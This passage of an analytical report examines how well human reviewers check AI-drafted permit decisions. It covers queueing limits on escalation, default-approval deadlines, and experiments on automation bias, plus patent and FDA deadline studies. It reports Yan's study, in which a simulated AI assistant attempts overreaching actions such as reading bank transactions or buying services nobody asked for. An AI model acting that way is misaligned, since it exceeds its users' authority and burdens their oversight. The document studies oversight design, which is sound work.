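Annual averages leave out waiting. Suppose the office sends its hardest cases to one wetland specialist, who also has 1,500 hours a year and needs 16 hours for each full review. She can complete about 94 reviews a year if she is never idle. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait before she starts a case is

average wait = review time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

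Utilization is the share of the specialist's time that arriving cases fill. As it rises from 80 to 95 percent, the average wait grows from 4 review times to 19. For her, that means an increase from 75 to 89 cases a year lengthens the wait from about two weeks to more than ten.

Waits grow quickly as a reviewer nears capacity because cases arrive unevenly. When several arrive at once, she needs spare time to clear them before the next group comes in, and she has very little if she is already busy 95 percent of the time. She also can't save an idle day in March to use in May. If cases arrive faster than she can review them, the queue keeps growing.

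In the model, cases arrive at random, review times vary a lot and the reviewer takes cases in order. If every review took exactly 16 hours, average waits would be half as long. Waits would be longer if builders all filed just before the construction season.

Several reviewers who share a queue do much better. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, gives the formula for cases that an AI system escalates to a group of people:

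average wait = chance that a new case has to wait ÷ (number of reviewers × reviews each can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With six reviewers, the average wait is 0.4 times the length of a review at 80 percent utilization and 2.9 times at 95 percent. If reviews take 2 hours, the average wait is less than six working hours even at 95 percent. Queues are therefore likely to cause trouble first where an agency has only one or two people who can judge a difficult question.

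An agency whose review queue is too long can accept the delay, add staff, escalate fewer cases or shorten the reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When cases exceed it, the organization must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers; the framework doesn't list shorter reviews as an option. A permit office that pauses its drafting software will still receive new applications.

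Of the four choices, shortening reviews can also most easily happen without anyone deciding on it, because a reviewer can spend 30 minutes on a file instead of an hour without asking permission. A delay shows up in the backlog, hiring staff requires a budget, and raising the escalation threshold requires a change in the rules or the software.

### When capacity sets the threshold

Suppose the specialist's full review costs $1,600 and a mistake would do $80,000 of harm. The cost rule for escalation then sends her any case with more than a 2 percent chance that an error would survive routine review. That chance depends on how good routine review is:

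chance that an error survives = chance that the draft is wrong × (1 − detection rate)

When routine reviewers have two hours and catch 80 percent of wrong drafts, a draft with a 10 percent chance of being wrong reaches the 2 percent threshold. When they have one hour and catch half, a draft with a 4 percent chance reaches it. As the caseload doubles, the office should therefore escalate drafts that it used to leave in routine review.

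The specialist, however, has no more hours than before. If she can take 75 cases a year without a long queue, the office has to raise the cutoff until only 75 drafts exceed it. Suppose the new cutoff is a 15 percent chance of being wrong. A draft with a 12 percent chance then stays in routine review, with a 6 percent chance that an error survives. The expected loss is $4,800, three times the cost of the specialist review that would probably have prevented it.

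If the instruction is to escalate "the 75 riskiest files" to a specialist, the files just below the cutoff become riskier as applications rise, even if nobody has decided that wetlands matter less. In a quiet year, the same instruction would send her files that don't need her review.

Some increase in the threshold can be justified because delay also hurts applicants. But at the new cutoff of 15 percent, the office leaves cases with an expected loss of up to $6,000 in routine review, when a full review would cost $1,600. Unless the delay is very expensive or the estimates are badly wrong, a second specialist would be worth hiring.

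Besanson argues that an organization can't set an escalation rule separately from the staffing that supports it, and that it should declare thresholds in advance. For a permit office, this would mean recording both the threshold that risk justifies and the one current staff can handle. If the office records only the second, a threshold set by a shortage of specialists looks like a judgment about risk.

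### Approval by default

In some permit programs, an application is approved automatically if the agency takes too long to decide. The Corps has such a rule for its nationwide permits. If the warehouse filled only 0.4 acres, the company could use the nationwide permit for commercial development, which has a half-acre limit.

Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), the company must send the Corps a notice before construction. It may start work if the Corps has not replied in writing within 45 days of receiving a complete notice. This default does not apply if the project might affect protected species or historic properties, or if it needs a waiver of the permit's limits. A company that plans its own wetland restoration generally needs the Corps to approve the final plan before work starts.

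These exceptions keep some of the most harmful mistakes from taking effect by default, but they protect a site only if someone recognizes that they apply. If the company's notice leaves out a protected salamander and the AI's intake check doesn't flag the omission, the Corps may treat the company as free to proceed after 45 days without a response.

The deadline is close to the time these reviews already take. PolicyRisk's *Army Corps Tweaks Permits to Ease Building While Protecting Waters* reports that the Corps took an average of 55 days to process such notices in fiscal 2024, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit. The 55-day average doesn't show how many projects went ahead by default, because it may include exempt cases and time spent waiting for missing documents.

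In the queueing model, the chance that a case passes by default, without a finished review, depends heavily on workload. The wetland specialist has about 185 hours for casework in 45 days, enough for between 11 and 12 full reviews. If she is busy 80 percent of the time, a case sent to her on the first day has about a 10 percent chance of being unfinished at the deadline. If she is busy 95 percent of the time, the chance is about 56 percent, so the cases that most need her judgment would be more likely than not to pass without it, unless she took them out of order.

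Pennsylvania introduced a stricter version for air quality general permits, which are standing approvals for common types of equipment. Pennsylvania DEP's *Draft Proposed Regulation 25 Pa. Code Chapters 121 and 127* (2026) gives the state's environmental agency 20 days to tell an applicant what is wrong with an application. The applicant must fix every deficiency by day 25, and the agency must decide by day 30, or day 35 if the applicant agrees to an extension. The applicant may proceed if the agency is late, but the agency must deny the application if the applicant is late.

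No one can pause the review period. If the reviewer and the applicant both use all their allotted time, the reviewer has five days to check the corrections. AI might help her find deficiencies by day 3 instead of day 20, which would give the applicant more time to fix them and her more time to check the fixes. But the agency could also use the faster screening to justify assigning her more files.

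Klehr Harrison's *Key Permitting Reforms in Pennsylvania's 2025-2026 Budget* describes a similar rule for some water permit renewals, which are approved by default after 60 days unless the applicant asks for more time. A bill published by the Kentucky Legislature would also set a 60-day limit for state licenses and permits that have no clear deadline. In California, homebuilders get automatic approval if a state agency misses its deadline on a project such as a coastal development, according to the firsttuesday Journal.

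A deadline can also change which kinds of permit an agency offers. Pennsylvania had planned to use a general permit to enforce new federal emission limits on existing oil and gas sites. According to the law firm Babst Calland, the agency decided this was "untenable" with only 30 days to review each application and now plans to write a regulation instead.

Besanson recommends that a system refuse an AI agent's escalated action if no person can review it while it can still be undone. Otherwise escalation stops working exactly when reviewers are overloaded. In his example, a purchase order of at least €50,000 is denied if no manager responds within ten minutes. There is also a good argument for the opposite rule, approval by default, because an agency should not be able to block a project by ignoring it.

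That rule suits purchasing better than permitting. An AI agent whose order is refused can try again, but a company whose permit is refused may lose its financing or a building season. Approving by default has its own risk, because a marsh is hard to restore once a company has filled it. Default approval therefore makes most sense for projects that could do little damage, and much less sense for cases that an agency has escalated because they might do a lot.

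Default approval can also give reviewers a reason to sign without reading. If the Corps misses the deadline, the project proceeds without the project-specific conditions that a written reply could have added. On day 44, a reviewer who has not read the file might therefore protect the wetland better by signing an AI draft with sensible conditions than by letting the deadline pass. The agency's records would then show a human decision on a case that no human had examined.

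### Models of a tired or hurried reviewer

The imaginary office and the queue both leave open how reviewers behave under pressure. Two simulations from 2026 try to represent this.

Turan, whose test of AI coding actions found that escalating everything overwhelmed the reviewer, used a simple rule for fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, a fixed number of cases. After that, her reliability drops by 2 percentage points with each case, down to a minimum of 20 percent:

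reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to catching 60 percent of dangerous actions by her 45th case and 20 percent from her 65th onward. Turan then varied her capacity and the share of the 125 actions that the software sent to her.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
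|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewer capacity mattered more than finding the ideal escalation threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw every action missed fewer dangerous ones than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw only the ideal share. For a permit office, this would be an argument for hiring reviewers before fine-tuning the escalation rule.

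But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledged that the main result follows directly from that assumption. If a reviewer's reliability falls far enough with each case, reviewing another case must eventually do more harm than good. The model also leaves out any recovery. Someone who approves short coding commands might handle 25 in an hour, but a permit reviewer who spends an hour on each file would need about three days for 25 files and would sleep in between. The model is too optimistic about fresh reviewers, though, because real ones still make mistakes.

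The second simulation is about when reviewers see the AI's advice. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, from the machine learning conference ICML, describes an "optimisation trap" in which early advice, condensed information and heavy workloads weaken review, while reviewers keep their formal authority. Four open-source language models played reviewers deciding who was eligible for welfare. A separate mathematical model tracked their attention and trust in the algorithm. The simulated reviewers made 16,070 decisions across 12 runs, or about 134 each per day.

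In some runs, reviewers saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional view, which lowered the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. In these runs, a more accurate algorithm also made them rely on it more in unusual cases. Shifts in reviewers' attention did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

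If people behave the same way, keeping review time at 2 hours per case would not be enough to keep the detection rate from falling. The warehouse reviewer would also need to look at the survey and form her own view before opening the draft. This step takes time, so an office with a backlog would be tempted to skip it.

The paper presents its results as evidence of an effect's direction, not as estimates of human behavior, so it would be a mistake to subtract 16.7 or 43.1 points from the imaginary office's 80 percent. Unlike human reviewers, language models don't get tired, worry about a supervisor's deadline or remember a marsh that dried out.

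Even the direction of an effect found in language models may not carry over to people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models checking compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how the work was done made some of the models confidently reject correct work. They did not make the models miss errors, although the usual worry is that such accounts make an overseer too trusting. A permit office that relied on simulated reviewers could therefore guard against the wrong kind of mistake.

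To learn how many wrong drafts a permit reviewer would catch in one hour compared with two, someone would have to test real reviewers, because no simulation can show this. The test would give them drafts with known errors and vary the time they had.

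## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Researchers have run parts of that test on civil servants, teachers, benefits caseworkers and doctors, usually by showing them incorrect advice and recording who follows it. Automation bias appeared in some of these experiments but not others. In several, people also made the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice.

### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

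Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of a high school that could keep only two of its three new teachers. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. They read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. Some participants, chosen at random, were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest were told that consultants had.

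| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

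The second and third studies also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch surname for others. Citizens of Dutch descent followed her score 12.3 percent of the time when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. They did so whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The civil servants did the opposite, following the score 5.0 percent of the time for the Moroccan surname and 8.3 percent for the Dutch one.

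The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud risk. A third of them mentioned the case when the survey asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been more a reaction to the scandal than typical of officials in general.

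The task was also much easier than checking a permit, because the evidence against the score was in the same table. When a draft leaves out an old inspection report, the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with. The comparison with human advice is also narrower than what a permit office needs. If reviewers trusted a consultant's wrong report as much as an AI's wrong draft, the experiment would show no automation bias, but the errors would still get into permits.

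Teachers in Greece did not fully correct a wrong score even when they could see which answers were right. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers one student exercise scored 5 out of 10 and attributed the score at random to a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The correct score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient by 3 points.

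When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points off on average, and those who thought it came from an AI about 1.6. Adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the score was too lenient, both groups ended up nearly 2 points off, with no reliable difference between them.

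The AI label had a small effect compared with the error that both groups left uncorrected. No group graded the same exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of that error came from the suggestion. But the results suggest that giving reviewers any starting answer, from a person or a machine, may affect their judgments more than telling them its source.

The teachers seem to have read harshness as a sign that the AI was competent, although the researchers asked about this only after the grading. If permit reviewers think the same way, they would be more likely to keep an excessive condition recommended by an AI, such as four acres of restoration where two would be enough. The applicant would at least notice that mistake and could appeal. The teachers had no time limit and little at stake, since each completed survey earned a charity 50 cents.

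### Checking answers to rule-based questions

Checking a building plan against a code is more like working out who qualifies for food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 answered without AI suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set how many suggestions were right.

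| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the less accurate chatbots helped on average, because the caseworkers found the questions hard. But on easy questions, where the control group did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 of 100 caseworkers would have answered an easy question correctly on their own, only about 25 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that AI advice can cause professionals to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

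The same caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. In the last group, at least 96 percent of suggestions were right, but the caseworkers answered only 76 percent of questions correctly, so they must have rejected correct suggestions on at least about a fifth of the questions. A permit office with similar reviewers might take their high override rate as proof of independent judgment, even though nearly all of the overrides would be mistakes.

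The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot only against their memory. A permit reviewer can consult the code if she has time.

Experts who have already formed their own view seem harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings and indicated how far they agreed. Of the 1,272 ratings compared, 312 contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of these errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They did worse when the AI had missed something (40 percent caught) than when it had reported something that was not there (51 percent).

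But missing an error did not usually make the experts' own ratings worse. They revised only 21 percent of their ratings after seeing a planted error, and the researchers classed 17 percent of those revisions as misdirected, or roughly 11 of the 312 ratings. When the AI was right, they revised only 17 percent of their ratings, so they probably gained little from it either. An official who signs an AI draft usually has no earlier answer of her own to fall back on, and any error she misses stays in the determination.

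### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An agentic AI system may ask for approval many times before it produces a draft. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

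The first group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides what needs approval | People | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | All overreaching actions blocked |
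|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the user sees everything | 34 | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 44 | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked every time. Most of the rule writers put off the decision by choosing "ask", which made up 114 of the group's 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. These approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

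The 66.8 percent approval rate is not quite comparable with the others. It leaves out some of the most cautious decisions, because people who had banned the assistant from reading private data never saw its requests to do so. This can't explain the low share blocked in total, which includes everything the bans stopped. Yan also added people to the third group after the original random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

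The second group may be the most instructive for a permit office. The AI model escalated all seven overreaching actions and only three others, so 70 percent of the requests these users saw were for something they had not asked for, compared with 39 percent in the first group. Yet these users approved no fewer of the overreaching actions than the first group did. An escalation threshold can pick out the right cases and still fail if the reviewer treats them like any others.

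Participants in the first group spent about eight seconds on each action. Participants in the study risked nothing real, and they may have had good reasons to approve some of the overreach. In the first group, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent let it announce their trip in public. A permit official would have training and a file to consult. But participants in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported a high degree of control, so an agency shouldn't rely on reviewers' own sense of control.

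### A risk score that improved decisions

The best result for human oversight comes from a randomized trial of real child protection decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Each team of about six people has only minutes per report and investigates about 30 percent of reports. For a random part of the trial's 4,681 observations, the teams could consult an algorithm that used past child protection records to score, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of ending up in foster care. They chose to consult it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

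Where the teams had access to the score, hospital visits for injuries later fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more overall. Differences in harm by race, sex and income shrank by half.

Notes from the teams' meetings help explain why. Workers who had the score paid more attention to things it did not cover, such as new information in the latest call and which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation. The gains were largest in complex cases. The workers also identified children with high scores who later came to little harm, which is some evidence that they could tell when the score was misleading.

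This trial is much stronger evidence than the survey experiments, because it measured injuries and took place in a working agency under time pressure. But it compared having a score with having none, so it can't show how often workers catch wrong scores. The workers had also helped design the tool and knew what it left out, whereas a permit reviewer may not know which documents the AI failed to find.

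### Less time and more at stake

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always judge the same image the same way twice. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, as the experts relied more on the AI's estimate. If permit reviewers respond the same way, an office that only counted missed errors would overlook the effect of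 time pressure, because each error would do more harm without the number of errors rising.

Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed, perhaps because some experiments showed people the AI's output before they made their own decision and others showed it after. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start. Those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. Both results make sense if people in a hurry stick with whatever came first. If so, a hurried permit reviewer who starts with a finished draft would stick with it.

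Two experiments on the effect of higher stakes conflict more directly. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake were more likely to override the AI, and their accuracy improved. Neither experiment closely resembles the pressure on a federal permit official, because the penalties in BAAJA are for late decisions rather than wrong ones.

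In the second of these papers, AI advice also made people less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong. Financial incentives made them somewhat more willing, but still less willing than people who had no AI advice. In permitting, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to return the application as incomplete or ask for another soil test. A reviewer who would have asked for the test after starting with only the company's documents may be less likely to ask if the AI has already drafted an approval for the warehouse.

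### Why rare errors are harder to find

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of those images, even though they knew the rate in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

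The students had not simply become careless. People who expect most cases to be fine tend to answer "fine" when they are unsure. Since they all lean the same way, adding more people may not help. If each person has a chance *p* of spotting a cancerous cell, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of three will spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each independently catch 80 percent of errors, a majority vote catches about 90 percent. If each catches only 48.9 percent, as the students did, the majority catches 48.4 percent, slightly less than one person alone. Epping and colleagues found that majority votes among up to seven students missed more cancerous cells in this condition than single students did. A permit office would catch more errors if any one of three reviewers could stop a draft, but the gain would be much smaller if they all tended to miss the same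 errors.

Participants in that experiment judged cell images, which takes seconds, and were not checking an AI's work. But permit reviewers may face a similar problem. The *EduPanel* experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. A quarter of the ratings were wrong, so that comes to about 137 correct objections and 96 mistaken ones. A permit reviewer with the same rates, checking 1,000 drafts of which only 40 were wrong, would raise about 18 correct objections and 96 mistaken ones.

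More than five in six of her doubts would be unfounded, and each would take up her time and might annoy an applicant. After a few months, she might reasonably want stronger evidence before objecting again. She would then raise many fewer false alarms, but she would also catch fewer than 18 of the 40 errors.

The time that checking takes also discourages the reviewer from looking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a whole document takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. By the same rule that applies to escalation, checking everything is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 4.5 percent (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

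The rule can make determinations worse when drafts improve. Suppose a reviewer follows it strictly and her checks catch every error. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, she checks them all and no errors reach the permits. If a software update lowers the draft error rate to 4 percent, she stops checking, and 40 errors in every 1,000 drafts reach the permits.

Real reviewers are unlikely to switch so abruptly. The paper tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the pattern the theory predicted. There is some evidence that people also ease off. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident. The calibration tests showed that a model can be very confident and wrong.

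### Long drafts and persuasive explanations

Unlike a bare score, a permit draft also includes reasons for its conclusion. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, studied 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Adding an explanation to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

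If the same figures applied to 1,000 permit drafts, 40 of them wrong, explanations would lead to about 41 more correct decisions on the good drafts and about two more missed errors. If a missed error did 50 times as much harm as a needless objection, the two extra missed errors would outweigh the 41 improvements. An agency that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would still see an improvement.

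*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when its prediction was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy. People who saw the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond, which is another reason not to treat time spent as proof of careful review.

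Doctors who check AI-written notes do something closer to reviewing a long draft. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn recorded appointments into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

This result is encouraging, but doctors have two advantages over a permit reviewer. Errors were common in the unreviewed notes, so the doctors had good reason to look for them. Doctors have also usually been at the appointment and can compare the note with their memory of it. Even so, the review cautions that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The *EduPanel* experts also had more trouble with omissions, and the most serious error in the warehouse draft was that it left out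 the failed restoration.

### Where the results conflict

Some researchers conclude that people trust AI too much, and others that they trust it too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The fact-checkers also gave AI too little weight, even though they put in less effort when its confidence was high.

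Both conclusions can be true of the same person. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Suppose an expert estimates 40 percent tumor cells, the AI estimates 60, and she settles on 50. She trusted the AI too little if the true figure is 60, and too much if it is 40. Whether a study reports too little trust or too much will depend partly on how often its AI was wrong, and people who can't tell good advice from bad will make both errors, as the benefits caseworkers did.

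The experiments also differed in what people could use to catch an error. The Dutch participants had a contrary evaluation in front of them and mostly rejected the score, while the caseworkers had only their memories and often gave in. But this doesn't explain why the Greek teachers, who had a list of the right answers, still left much of the error in place. The reason may be that the Dutch participants had to pick one teacher, while the Greek teachers could move a 5 to a 6 and feel that they had corrected it. Many permit conditions are also numbers that a reviewer can partly correct. If the AI drafts a requirement for one acre of restoration where the rules call for three, a reviewer may raise it to two.

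The child protection trial differs from the others mainly in what the tool left for people to do. The score summarized a family's history, but social workers still had to read the new report and decide whether to investigate. A tool that drafts permit determinations also does the reading and supplies a conclusion. The trial is therefore better evidence about tools that help staff decide which applications need a closer look, such as the risk tool planned in Minnesota, than about drafting tools.

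## Deadlines and caseloads in regulatory review without AI

Patent examiners and drug regulators have backlogs to clear and supervisors waiting for decisions, unlike most people in those experiments. Researchers have compared these officials' decisions under more and less time pressure. The officials worked without AI, so automation bias can't explain their mistakes.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when they are promoted

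A US patent examiner reads an application, searches for prior art (earlier patents and publications that describe similar inventions) and decides whether to grant the patent. The Patent Office sets how many hours she should spend on each application, based on the technology and her pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by about 10 to 15 percent.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure the effect of having less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so that examiners who were lenient from the start would not distort the result.

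| Pay grade | Hours per application, AI patents | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 points | +3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 points | +4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 points | +6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 points | +8.4 points |
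| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |

By the time an examiner reached the GS-14 pay grade, she had about half as many hours for each application as when she started, and she granted 10 to 19 percentage points more of her applications. The office as a whole granted 68 percent of applications.

Examiners at higher grades also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 55 percent of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure, partly because it leaves out the applications that examiners rejected.

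Examiners also relied less on rejections for obviousness, which are especially slow to prepare. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner often has to combine several earlier documents, none of which describes the whole invention.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra patents were mistakes by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. The foreign offices also make mistakes, but an American examiner's promotion should not affect their decisions.

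The difficulty of the applications probably doesn't explain these results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of 8 to 15 examiners who work on the same technology. The share of applications from large companies and the share already filed abroad both barely changed as examiners rose in rank.

A promotion changes an examiner's pay as well as the hours, but grant rates did not rise when examiners got raises within a grade. They eventually fell as examiners spent longer at one grade. After more than eight years at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade, perhaps because they had learned to find grounds for rejection faster.

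Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. Grant rates rose before examiners gained formal power to sign alone, which happens only at the last two steps in the table, but supervisors may have informally checked less as an examiner advanced. Frakes and Wasserman answer that an examiner who was slacking off would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. That is not entirely convincing, since someone avoiding work might well start with the most laborious part.

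Either explanation counts against sign-off as a safeguard. A senior examiner must review a junior examiner's decisions until the junior reaches the last two steps, yet the grant rate still rose by 7 to 15 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-13. Juniors may have searched less, or seniors may have checked less, but the review did not eliminate the increase. A senior examiner is in a similar position to an official who signs an AI draft, because the file may contain no sign of an earlier invention that the junior missed.

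Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. The office would reject 46 of every 100 applications instead of 32. If all 14 extra grants were mistakes, examiners were approving about 30 percent of the applications they would have rejected with more time. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those patents were presumably valid. Even so, the estimate makes the fall in detection assumed for the imaginary permit office more plausible.

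The hours the Patent Office allowed examiners for each application had hardly changed since 1976, and the office was slow to reconsider them. In a 2010 report the office commissioned, a junior examiner told the consultants, "I'm essentially fighting for my life." That year the office gave examiners two more hours for every application.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the agency aims to finish 90 percent of its reviews on time. The original limits were 6 months for priority drugs, such as those for conditions with no satisfactory treatment, and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997. Missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees.

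The deadlines changed when the agency made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12, then in month 10 after the deadline moved to that month. The difficulty of the drugs probably doesn't explain that shift.

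Whether the deadlines also made drugs less safe is much more disputed. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in March 2008 that drugs approved near the deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of its officials said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, denied that deadlines affected safety, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

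Carpenter published a correction that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent label for severe risks. The rate for 226 other drugs was 5 percent. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA itself had missed "a whole bunch."

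Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings make a large difference. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs were near the deadline, since 88 of 314 is far from a vast majority.

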